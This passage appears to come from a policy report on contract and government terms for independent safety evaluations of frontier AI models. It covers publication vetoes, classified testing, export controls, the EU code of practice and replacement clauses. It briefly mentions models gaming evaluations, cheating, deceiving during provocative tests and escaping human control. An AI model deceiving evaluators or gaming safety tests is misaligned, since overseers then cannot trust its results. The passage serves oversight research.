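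When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, it also said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

The proposal has weak points. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum's members are the companies that the assessors would examine. If contributions are voluntary, a company can also leave after a bad report. Rotating assessors is difficult because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate in NPR. Far fewer can test for dangerous biology, and each new team would need time to learn how a company's systems work.

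A pooled fund also cannot guarantee access to a model. If a developer can still refuse an assessor it dislikes, that assessor may have funding but nothing to test. Companies that join should therefore commit their money for several years and agree to admit any assessor the fund selects who passes a security check. They should also give the fund computing credits to distribute, so that no evaluator depends on one developer's goodwill for its tokens.

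## Conditions set by governments

Governments can often get the access to models that a pooled fund cannot guarantee. They also have knowledge that companies lack, such as how nuclear weapons work or which hostile groups want them. But their conditions can be much harsher than a developer's. Disclosing a government secret may lead to prison rather than the lawsuit that may follow from breaking a developer's NDA. The lawyer or board member who would normally approve an agreement may not be allowed to read all of it. The government that sponsors a test may also be able to stop the developer from selling the model.

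The table gives a simplified picture of the main mechanisms in the United States.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | Possible result of a breach | Who may read the restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | Use of the model and the findings | The end of the arrangement, or a contract claim if it is binding | Whoever the parties choose |
| Research agreement | Publication, data and ownership | A contract claim | Whoever the parties choose |
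| Security review | Publication of a draft before an agency has read it | A contract claim or loss of clearance | Authors and reviewers |
| Controlled unclassified information | Sharing of marked material | Loss of the contract, and sometimes legal penalties | People with a lawful government purpose |
| Classification | Any disclosure to people without clearance | Up to ten years in prison for many offences | Cleared people who need it for their work |
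| Export control | Release to foreign countries or foreign nationals | Up to 20 years in prison for a deliberate violation | Anyone not barred by nationality, location or a sanctions list |

Several of these conditions can apply to one project. A developer might sign a voluntary agreement, have its model tested in a classified room, and then find that the government has placed the model under export control.

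### Voluntary testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements of this kind with the US government in August 2024. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and study how to test them and reduce their risks. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The institute later became CAISI and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

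The government renegotiated these agreements in 2026 and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, so signing can give people beyond the center's small staff access to a developer's model.

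NIST's announcement does not cover who may publish the findings, how long the center keeps them, or whether a developer may quote them. The full agreements have apparently never been made public. In practice, the US government has decided what its own testers publish. In late 2024, the American and British institutes released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had the center take down its May announcement.

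The halt on publishing seems to have continued after the reason for it ended. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the new testing arrangements. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center was still not publishing. An evaluator or developer that relies on a government to publish should therefore ask for a publication date, as it would with a company.

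The center has also lost some of its distance from politicians. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. AP's sources said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings, while supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. AP gives no example of an altered finding, but without published reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice one.

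Britain's AISI is in a stronger position than America's CAISI. AP puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that developers can publish at least some of AISI's findings. It is weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, because the US government may have kept CAISI's findings secret.

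AISI's terms are not fully public either. The British government has published short, non-binding memoranda with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these do not set out detailed rules for testing before release. The institute has sometimes published findings without identifying the company concerned. Its early results for several large language models, for example, showed what such models could do without naming them, so readers could not tell which to avoid. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, officials and government contractors can also be prosecuted for some damaging disclosures.

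### Research agreements

Government terms can allow broad publication when the research is less sensitive. NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, a public template, covers a programme in which people try out companies' chatbots on tasks such as planning meals or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. NIST may publish the chatbot's answers, the assessors' scores and its own analysis at any time, with personal details removed. The company has no right to review or approve the text.

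The company may publish its chatbot's answers once the project ends, but not the rest of the conversation logs. It must not suggest that the government endorses its product. The template also preserves existing legal protections for whistleblowers.

The exit terms are particularly good. A company can leave with 30 days' notice. NIST must then stop using the company's chatbot, but it keeps the answers it has already collected. Unlike the silent exit in METR's four-company pilot, keeping the answers removes most of the benefit of leaving over a bad result.

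A safety evaluator should avoid one weakness in the template, which lets a company identify its own answers in a NIST publication but does not require NIST to name the company. If NIST leaves the names out, companies can choose to identify themselves only when their results are good. The agreement also rules out using the results for oversight or certification, which probably makes companies more willing to accept its openness.

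A government can also change what a research partnership studies. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised cooperative research agreement to members of its AI safety consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected from members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". According to Wired, NIST had also dropped language encouraging work on discrimination by AI models based on sex, race, age or wealth, and on tools for tracing the origin of digital content.

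The revision changed what the partnership asked of its members, which is a condition on scope. Nothing in Wired's account suggests that it banned them from studying fairness on their own. If a consortium stops testing whether a model rejects job applicants because of their age, its later reports will contain no finding of age discrimination, and a reader who missed the revision might be reassured. Members of such a partnership should have the original scope dated and attached to the agreement, and should ask that any change require their written consent and appear in later reports.

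### Security review and the fundamental research exclusion

An agency that funds research or shares secrets may want to read papers before publication. For people who have seen the most sensitive intelligence, the duty to submit their writing for review can last for life. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the US Supreme Court still let the government take his earnings from it. Before an evaluator's staff accept security clearances, they should find out which of their future papers they would have to submit.

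Accepting a limit on publication can also change the legal status of the research. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, concerns federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify it.

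US export rules include a related exception, the *fundamental research exclusion*. The Commerce Department does not control technology or software that results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Suppose a university team is developing a method that makes AI models better at finding software flaws, and one member is a foreign national.

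1. While the team is free to publish, the exclusion covers its method, and everyone can work on it.
2. A sponsor asks for the right to approve publication. The team agrees, and the exclusion no longer applies.
3. The university now has to check whether the method is a controlled technology. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same American laboratory.
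4. If the rules require a licence for that country, the university must get one or keep the colleague away from the method.

Many results would need no licence even without the exclusion. But someone has to check each one.

The wording of the publication clause can determine whether the exclusion applies. It still applies if the sponsor may review a draft only to catch its own proprietary information or protect a patent. OpenAI's first contract excerpt includes a right to approve any publication and doesn't list the grounds for refusal, so the exclusion would probably be lost. A temporary ban on publication suspends the exclusion until the ban ends. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper for US government review may still release whatever the review allows.

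The exclusion also covers only what the research produces, so a restricted model supplied by a sponsor remains restricted. The State Department's separate rules for military technology have a similar exclusion, but it covers only research at accredited American universities, so an independent evaluator such as METR could not use it. This legal risk helps explain why the universities surveyed by COGR and AAU negotiated for so long over clauses that a sponsor might have thought minor.

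### Controlled unclassified information

NSDD-189 offers a choice between open and classified research, but governments also have a large category in between. In the United States, *controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is material that an agency holds, or that someone creates for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows the agency to protect. Recipients don't need a security clearance, but they must have a lawful government purpose. An evaluator that stores CUI for an agency may have to meet about 100 security requirements, which could be expensive for a small organisation.

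An agency can hide a conclusion by marking it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), without classifying it. If a contract allows the agency to mark "evaluation results" as CUI, the agency could mark the sentence "the model broke into four of the ten networks" along with the code that the model used. Before work begins, the evaluator should ask the agency which CUI category on the National Archives' public list applies, and which law supports it. The contract should also specify which parts of a report the agency expects to mark and when the marking will end. A CUI marking alone does not justify refusing a freedom-of-information request, so the agency may have to defend its decision later.

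### Classification

Classification is stricter, because only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it, and they may not pass it on to a worried colleague or a journalist. The 2009 executive order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. It let people with authorised access challenge a classification, but gave no such right to readers who did not know the information existed.

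Most staff at AI labs have no security clearance, according to a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company may therefore need approvers with clearance before it can decide whether to accept a classified term.

Classified tests are also hard to correct. Readers of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol could see how much the report's estimate depended on the treatment of cheating, and could argue about it. If a classified test had the same problem, only the few people with clearance could notice it, and the developer might know only that its model had passed or failed.

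Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had been evaluating its models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership that began in February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results, and it does not receive all the evidence about its own model because NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

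There are strong reasons for this. A nuclear expert who explains why a model's answer is wrong may reveal the right one. American law also treats much information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it as such. It is unclear how far courts would apply this rule to private citizens. In 1979, the government obtained a court order blocking a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information was published elsewhere.

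NNSA used some of this knowledge to prepare a list of warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts in a test on artificial examples, with no false alarms. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

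Readers can evaluate part of this claim. The classifier missed about one worrying prompt in 20. It raised no false alarms in the test, but even a test with none in 300 harmless prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could mean many wrongly flagged conversations on a service with millions of users. Readers still cannot tell whether Claude could give serious help to someone building a bomb. Anthropic can reasonably cite the partnership as evidence that it takes the risk seriously, but it should not present it as evidence that the risk is low.

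### The June 2026 framework

The order that halted CAISI's reports also created a new testing process for advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, whom they choose with the government.

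The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These seem intended largely to protect developers, whose secrets the government would receive. But they could also give a developer grounds to object when an agency wants to publish an unwelcome result. The order does not mention a public report, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

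Thirty days may also be too short. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated tests that take one to two weeks including checks and reporting, standard tests that take another one to two weeks, and intensive expert tests that can take several weeks. UK AISI moves to the slower tests when the quicker ones find something worrying. If the first two stages each took two weeks, only two of the 30 days would be left for expert tests of what might be the most dangerous model.

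The government finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it, so most of what the public knows comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), it has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release. Companies sent back changes to a draft, but those involved have since had to rely largely on memory.

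A developer cannot sort a government's conditions clause by clause if it has no document that contains them. After an unclassified meeting, it could at least write down what officials said it had to do, send them the note and ask for corrections. This would give its lawyers and safety staff a text to examine and make it harder for either side to change the terms later without admitting it.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI, because if American rules do prevent such sharing, a developer might have to break its promise to the British institute, and readers would lose findings from the evaluator that has recently been more visible. A developer should ask about this before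 accepting, and any agreement with AISI should let the institute report it if another government's rules cut off its access.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the public needs to know how the government chooses which models to approve. An early release contained 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as almost entirely redacted. The group then narrowed its request. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September.

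Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's October 30 letter and the index that came with it. The government withheld every page of the 30 records it found.

| Record | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation and privilege |
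| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with an official's earlier statement. According to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, but in August the framework itself was not, and the White House chose not to publish it. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework since August, which the rules allow in some circumstances even after a request. If they did not, the exemption should not apply. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

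A newer set of commitments may create more work for outside evaluators. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. None of the reported commitments requires the auditor's findings to be public. Auditors should settle in their contracts whether findings will be published, before the deadline gives the companies a reason to hurry.

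### Export control

The government can also restrict a model directly. According to Conner, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, ten days after the president signed the order. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the action a sudden ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban can shut down a whole service if the company cannot quickly determine its users' nationality.

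Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

These cases give reason to doubt that "voluntary" testing is voluntary in practice. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the government has created a licensing system in practice. The two think tanks come from different political traditions, which makes their agreement more persuasive. A company can legally decline a voluntary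 test, but it has to consider what the government might do in response.

The Commerce Department's two roles make this worse, because it contains the center that tests models (CAISI) and also has the power to restrict exports. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the department acted, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Anthropic's cooperation is therefore less likely to have supplied the grounds for the ban. Other developers may still wonder whether answering a government tester frankly will lead to another ban.

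The possible loss can easily outweigh a developer's concern about a publication clause. If a model earned a hypothetical $10 million a day, 19 days offline would cost $190 million. A developer facing that risk might accept secrecy that it would never accept from a university, or praise a test that it considered poor. Separating the testers from the officials who restrict models would help, as would a written limit on how the government may use what it learns. That limit should still let testers pass on evidence of serious danger, since governments have good reason to test these models.

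Export controls can also exclude outside evaluators. A ban on foreign users could prevent AISI's staff, and foreign nationals who work for American evaluators, from testing a model. An evaluation agreement should require the developer to apply for any licence the evaluator needs, and allow the evaluator to tell readers if it had to stop work because the licence did not arrive.

### What should stay secret

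The case for secrecy is strongest for details that an attacker could use. AISI explains that assessing a risk properly often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A public list of questions about making a virus would be a partial guide to making one. Classified tests are also less likely to leak into training data. Even the threshold for a covered model could help a developer adjust a model to score just below it.

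Far less of this applies to conclusions. The finding that a model can help an expert attack a power grid does not explain how to do it, but it gives power companies reason to prepare, customers reason to ask about safeguards, and other scientists a result to check. It also lets the public judge whether the government acted sensibly. Secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare how officials treated two companies with similar results.

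People with quite different views on AI regulation support separating what may need to stay secret from what can be disclosed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from an advocacy coalition, likewise accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay secret. In August, senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). An evaluation report could also have an unclassified main text and a classified annex.

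| Information | Reason to keep it secret | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and methods of attack | They could help an attacker or spoil the test | Cleared reviewers only |
| Exact scores and thresholds | A developer could aim just below a threshold | Cleared reviewers, with a broad range for the public |
| Whether the model crossed the threshold | It could draw attackers to a weak model | Public after a fixed delay for repairs |
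| That the test took place | It could reveal an unreleased product | Public once the model is released |
| The programme's rules and legal basis | Little, if test details are separate | Public from the start |

The third row is the hardest. If a developer has already published a model's weights, nobody can repair every copy, and announcing that the model is useful to terrorists could lead them to use it. The agency might be right to delay the announcement longer, but defenders would also need the warning, and attackers may discover the ability themselves. Someone outside the agency should review the delay at regular intervals, because an agency that missed a danger has its own reasons to keep quiet about it.

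A public statement can be useful without disclosing any dangerous detail:

> A government agency tested the final version of this model for 20 days. The model crossed the agency's threshold for dangerous cyber ability. The developer then added safeguards, but the agency tested the model again and found ways around some of them. The agency has classified the tasks, scores and threshold. The developer has not seen the tasks and cannot confirm the result.

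Under the four-tier scheme, a government's right to classify only the tasks would usually belong in Tier 2, because a cleared scientist has to check whether the test is sound. A right to classify the conclusion belongs in Tier 3 if the developer may disclose that right, as Anthropic did with its nuclear testing, and in Tier 4 if it may not. A developer that still wants the agency's help in finding dangers could ask for private advice under a separate agreement. It should then not claim publicly that the government has tested the model, because readers would not know that the result might have been bad.

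## Negotiating terms and deciding when to refuse

A developer can do little about a government's secrecy laws, but the parties can negotiate most other conditions. An evaluator that wants a clause changed has a stronger case if the developer has already promised a regulator not to use such a clause. The European Union and three American states now have rules that affect evaluation contracts, but these rules do little to restrict the worst clauses.

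### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, for example by helping terrorists make weapons or by escaping human control. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another. The European Commission could start enforcing the duties on August 2, 2026.

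A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agrees, under Appendix 3 of the safety chapter, to have qualified outsiders evaluate its model in addition to its own staff. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

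Under Appendix 3.4, the company must give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also supply relevant information about training data and past results, enough computing power and engineering help, and enough time, at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' tests without their express permission. A company that has signed the code therefore could not insist on clause E of the invented agreement, which lets it keep the test prompts.

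The code is weaker on publication. The company must send evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but only to the extent that doing so respects existing confidentiality duties and lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The wording implies that evaluators already have this control, but the code doesn't give it to them, and an NDA may already have taken it away.

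People who test a model after its release get firmer protection. Under Measure 3.5 in the full text of Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access. It may not retaliate, legally or technically, over their tests or publications if they follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service. It may delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance if disclosure would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, so in the earlier example, where the developer released the model on day 28 and received the draft on day 30, readers would wait about 44 days after release instead of 62.

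The code's glossary may be the most useful part for a negotiator. It defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching conclusions, including through contractual safeguards. A developer that insists on rewriting conclusions may therefore get an evaluation that does not count under the code. The same could happen if the evaluator could not keep operating without the developer's free computing.

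None of this cancels a clause in a signed contract. A developer that enforces a conflicting clause fails to follow the code and has to answer to the Commission, but the evaluator has no obvious way to enforce the code.

### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025) mainly protects developers' own staff. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make or enforce any contract that stops a "covered employee" from warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Covered employees are those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that there is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously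 injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Outside evaluators get no such protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. The institute also calls the maximum state fine for retaliation, $10,000, meagre for companies with revenues above $500 million, though employees can sue as well.

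The Californian ban also covers contracts in which a developer accepts someone else's conditions, so a developer may not agree to a foundation's confidentiality clause that would stop its safety staff from speaking about such a danger. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. Staff may therefore lose this protection where secrecy is strictest, and a developer should ask for an exception for warnings in the federal contract.

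New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section in the amended text published by the New York State Senate. Members of the public, including evaluators, may report a critical safety incident to a new state office. However, the Act does not release them from an NDA, and most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm. Discovering that a model could help someone build a weapon would not qualify, nor would deception by the model during a test designed to provoke it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and serious danger to even one person. An evaluator should ask a lawyer whether that law covers the staff of a separate organisation.

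The RAISE Act does have a good rule about redactions. When a developer publishes the safety documents the Act requires, it may redact them only for listed reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. The rule does not apply to an evaluator's own report, but an evaluator can ask for the same terms.

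Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company obeys the Act and has adequate internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The auditor gets all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

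An audit of this kind could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without showing whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. The developer could still demand a veto in its contract with a separate evaluator. The Illinois law also protects covered employees who report concerns, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| Clause | What the rules change | What they leave to the contract |
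|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the test questions | Under the European code, it needs the evaluator's permission | Tests for companies that have not signed |
| Access lasts only a few days | The code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests | Shorter access that the developer can justify |
| The developer must approve publication | The code normally limits delay to 30 business days for qualifying tests of released models | Reports on unreleased models |
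| Employees may not warn the authorities | California forbids this for covered employees | Federal contracts that conflict with the law |
| Outside evaluators may not warn the authorities | Little, except perhaps New York's general whistleblower law | Almost everything |
| The terms are secret | New York and Illinois require a summary of how far outsiders were involved | Who could block or edit the report |
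| The sponsor may leave silently | The code requires a justification to the AI Office if no outsider took part | What the public learns |

### Replacement clauses

An evaluator has to negotiate the remaining terms. There appears to be no published set of replacement clauses for AI evaluations, so the table below is a proposal based on the problems described in earlier sections. The evaluator asks for the second column, can settle for the third with the approval that its tier requires, and refuses the fourth.

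| Difficult clause | First request | Fallback | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of publication | Review, with removal of listed secrets only | Approval of passages that use non-public information, with a right to tell readers | Approval that the evaluator may not disclose |
| Open-ended delay | Publication on release or on a fixed date, whichever is earlier | A later fixed date, with the test made public on release | No end date and no right to say that results exist |
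| Secrecy of terms | Publication of every condition that affects the report | An agreed summary | Total secrecy, if the sponsor can hide a conclusion |
| Silent exit | Public notice of any withdrawal | Silence only if the sponsor leaves before it sees results | A single sponsor's right to leave silently at any time |
| No exception for warnings | Freedom to warn any competent authority | Named authorities, with 24 hours' notice to the sponsor | No exception |

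The following wording is illustrative and is not legal advice. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the agreement and the country.

> 1. *Review.* The Sponsor may comment on the draft. It may require the Evaluator to remove information only if it is listed in Schedule A, and must identify each passage and the item that covers it. It may not remove or change a conclusion.
>
> 2. *Date.* The Evaluator may publish from the day of the model's release or from [date], whichever comes first, if the Sponsor has had the draft for seven days. The Sponsor's silence counts as consent.
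>
> 3. *Terms.* The Evaluator may publish the summary of this agreement in Schedule B and state how the Sponsor used its rights.
>
> 4. *Exit.* Either party may end the evaluation. If the Sponsor has received any results, the Evaluator may announce that the evaluation ended, who ended it and why, without revealing information listed in Schedule A. If the model is unreleased, the Evaluator must wait until the date fixed by clause 2 to make the announcement.
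>
> 5. *Warnings.* Nothing in this agreement prevents the Evaluator or its staff from giving an authority listed in Schedule C, in confidence, the information it needs to assess a risk that they reasonably believe could cause serious harm. This clause continues after the agreement ends.

The parties should finalize Schedule A before testing starts. Clause 1 then protects the sponsor's secrets without the unlimited approval right in OpenAI's published excerpt. If the sponsor can add to the schedule after reading the results, clause 1 becomes an approval right again.

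Clause 2 sets a fixed date, so it still applies if the model is never released. A sponsor with a legitimate product secret can ask for a later date or for a report that doesn't name the model.

Sponsors may resist clause 5 most, because an evaluator could pass trade secrets to a government after a false alarm. The clause limits this risk by naming the recipients and requiring confidence. Its threshold is deliberately lower than California's, because an evaluator that finds a dangerous ability can rarely tell whether it would kill ten people or a hundred. If the sponsor wants notice first, New York's law provides a benchmark. Developers there will have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury and 72 hours to report other critical incidents, far less than the three weeks a sponsor might request to prepare its response.

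For classified work, the list should include someone independent of the programme, such as the agency's inspector general. That person needs clearance because a contract cannot authorise a disclosure that criminal law forbids.

In return, the evaluator can offer concessions that do not affect its conclusions. It might work at the developer's offices, limit access to four named people, accept an outside security inspection or keep attack details out of the report permanently. These concessions address the reasons sponsors usually give for wanting approval. If a sponsor accepts them all and still insists on a veto, protecting secrets was probably not its main concern.

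### Who needs whom

An evaluator usually needs access to a developer's unreleased model more than the developer needs that particular evaluator, because only the developer can provide the model, but it can often find another evaluator or rely on its own tests. For example, SecureBio cut the scope of its Astra tests to fit OpenAI's schedule.

A refusal by one evaluator may therefore change nothing. Suppose three organisations can test for a particular biological danger, and each has a 50% chance of refusing a secret veto. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. If all three follow a public standard that rules out secret vetoes, the developer has to change the clause or go without them. The voluntary standard AEF-1 already gives evaluators a shared benchmark for testing time, and they could agree on similar minimums for publication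 and warnings. Evaluators compete for work, so they should check any joint standard against competition law, though a public minimum for independence should be easier to defend than an agreement on fees.

Legal duties also help evaluators negotiate. A developer that follows the European code needs an evaluator who counts as independent, and the Illinois audits will add to demand, so qualified organisations should be able to ask for better terms. But a developer can also meet a legal duty by choosing the most accommodating organisation that qualifies. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper would make this harder by having the government license and oversee the auditors.

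A company could also offer terms that nobody accepts and then report that it found no evaluator. The code requires the company to justify such a claim to the AI Office. An evaluator should keep the right to give the AI Office its own account if it declines, so it should check that any NDA it signs before negotiations allows this.

Developers sometimes have less bargaining power than the sponsor. A company can easily turn down a small grant with bad conditions, but only a government can offer classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. A developer that needs this knowledge should concentrate on securing the right to describe the arrangement honestly, because the government is unlikely to give up control of the secrets.

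### Evidence now or better terms later

One reason to accept imperfect terms is that the model might otherwise go untested. Even an unpublished finding can lead a developer to fix a problem, and Brundage and colleagues report that government tests have led to such fixes. Access can also grow with trust, as METR's has since its first pilots.

A compromised evaluation can do harm. The developer can announce that independent experts tested its model, and few customers will look up the terms. The developer then offers the next evaluator the same contract, with the first evaluator's signature as a precedent.

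How serious this is depends on what the sponsor can do to the report. In the invented figures used earlier, the test clears 760 of 1,000 models, and 40 of those 760 have a serious problem, so a model with a favorable report has about a 5% chance of having one. If sponsors only block adverse reports, that chance doesn't change, because the favorable reports still cover the same 760 models.

Suppose instead that sponsors can rewrite reports, and turn half of the 240 adverse ones into favorable ones. Another 80 models with a serious problem and 40 sound ones then receive favorable reports. The chance of a serious problem after a favorable report rises to almost 14% (120 out of 880), and readers cannot tell which reports to distrust. A disclosed veto is therefore much easier to tolerate than a power to rewrite. The difference shrinks if evaluators soften their reports to get them approved, because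 this has a similar effect to rewriting by the sponsor.

One reason to refuse is to protect the evaluator's reputation, since readers trust its name because it does not accept just any terms. A refusal may also force the developer to offer better terms. However, the developer may release the model anyway, and if the refusal is private, the developer may lose nothing.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many repairs are lost when an evaluator refuses. If developers fix half of the 160 serious problems that the test finds, they repair 80 models. If the evaluator refuses and a less skilled competitor takes over and finds only 100 of the problems, developers repair 50 models, which is 30 fewer. All 80 repairs are lost if nobody takes over, and none are lost if the competitor is just as good. Refusal therefore loses the fewest repairs where other capable evaluators exist, but it also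 puts the least pressure on the developer there, unless the others refuse too.

When the evaluator may disclose a condition, the case for accepting it is usually stronger if the evaluator has rare skills and the developer has shown that it acts on findings. The case for refusing is stronger if the developer mainly wants to use the evaluator's name in its announcement. The evaluator can test for this by offering private advice without public endorsement, which should interest a developer that wants the evidence.

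### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The best-known refusal in AI contracting was over military use of a model rather than evaluation, but it shows how much harm a powerful customer can do to a company that refuses.

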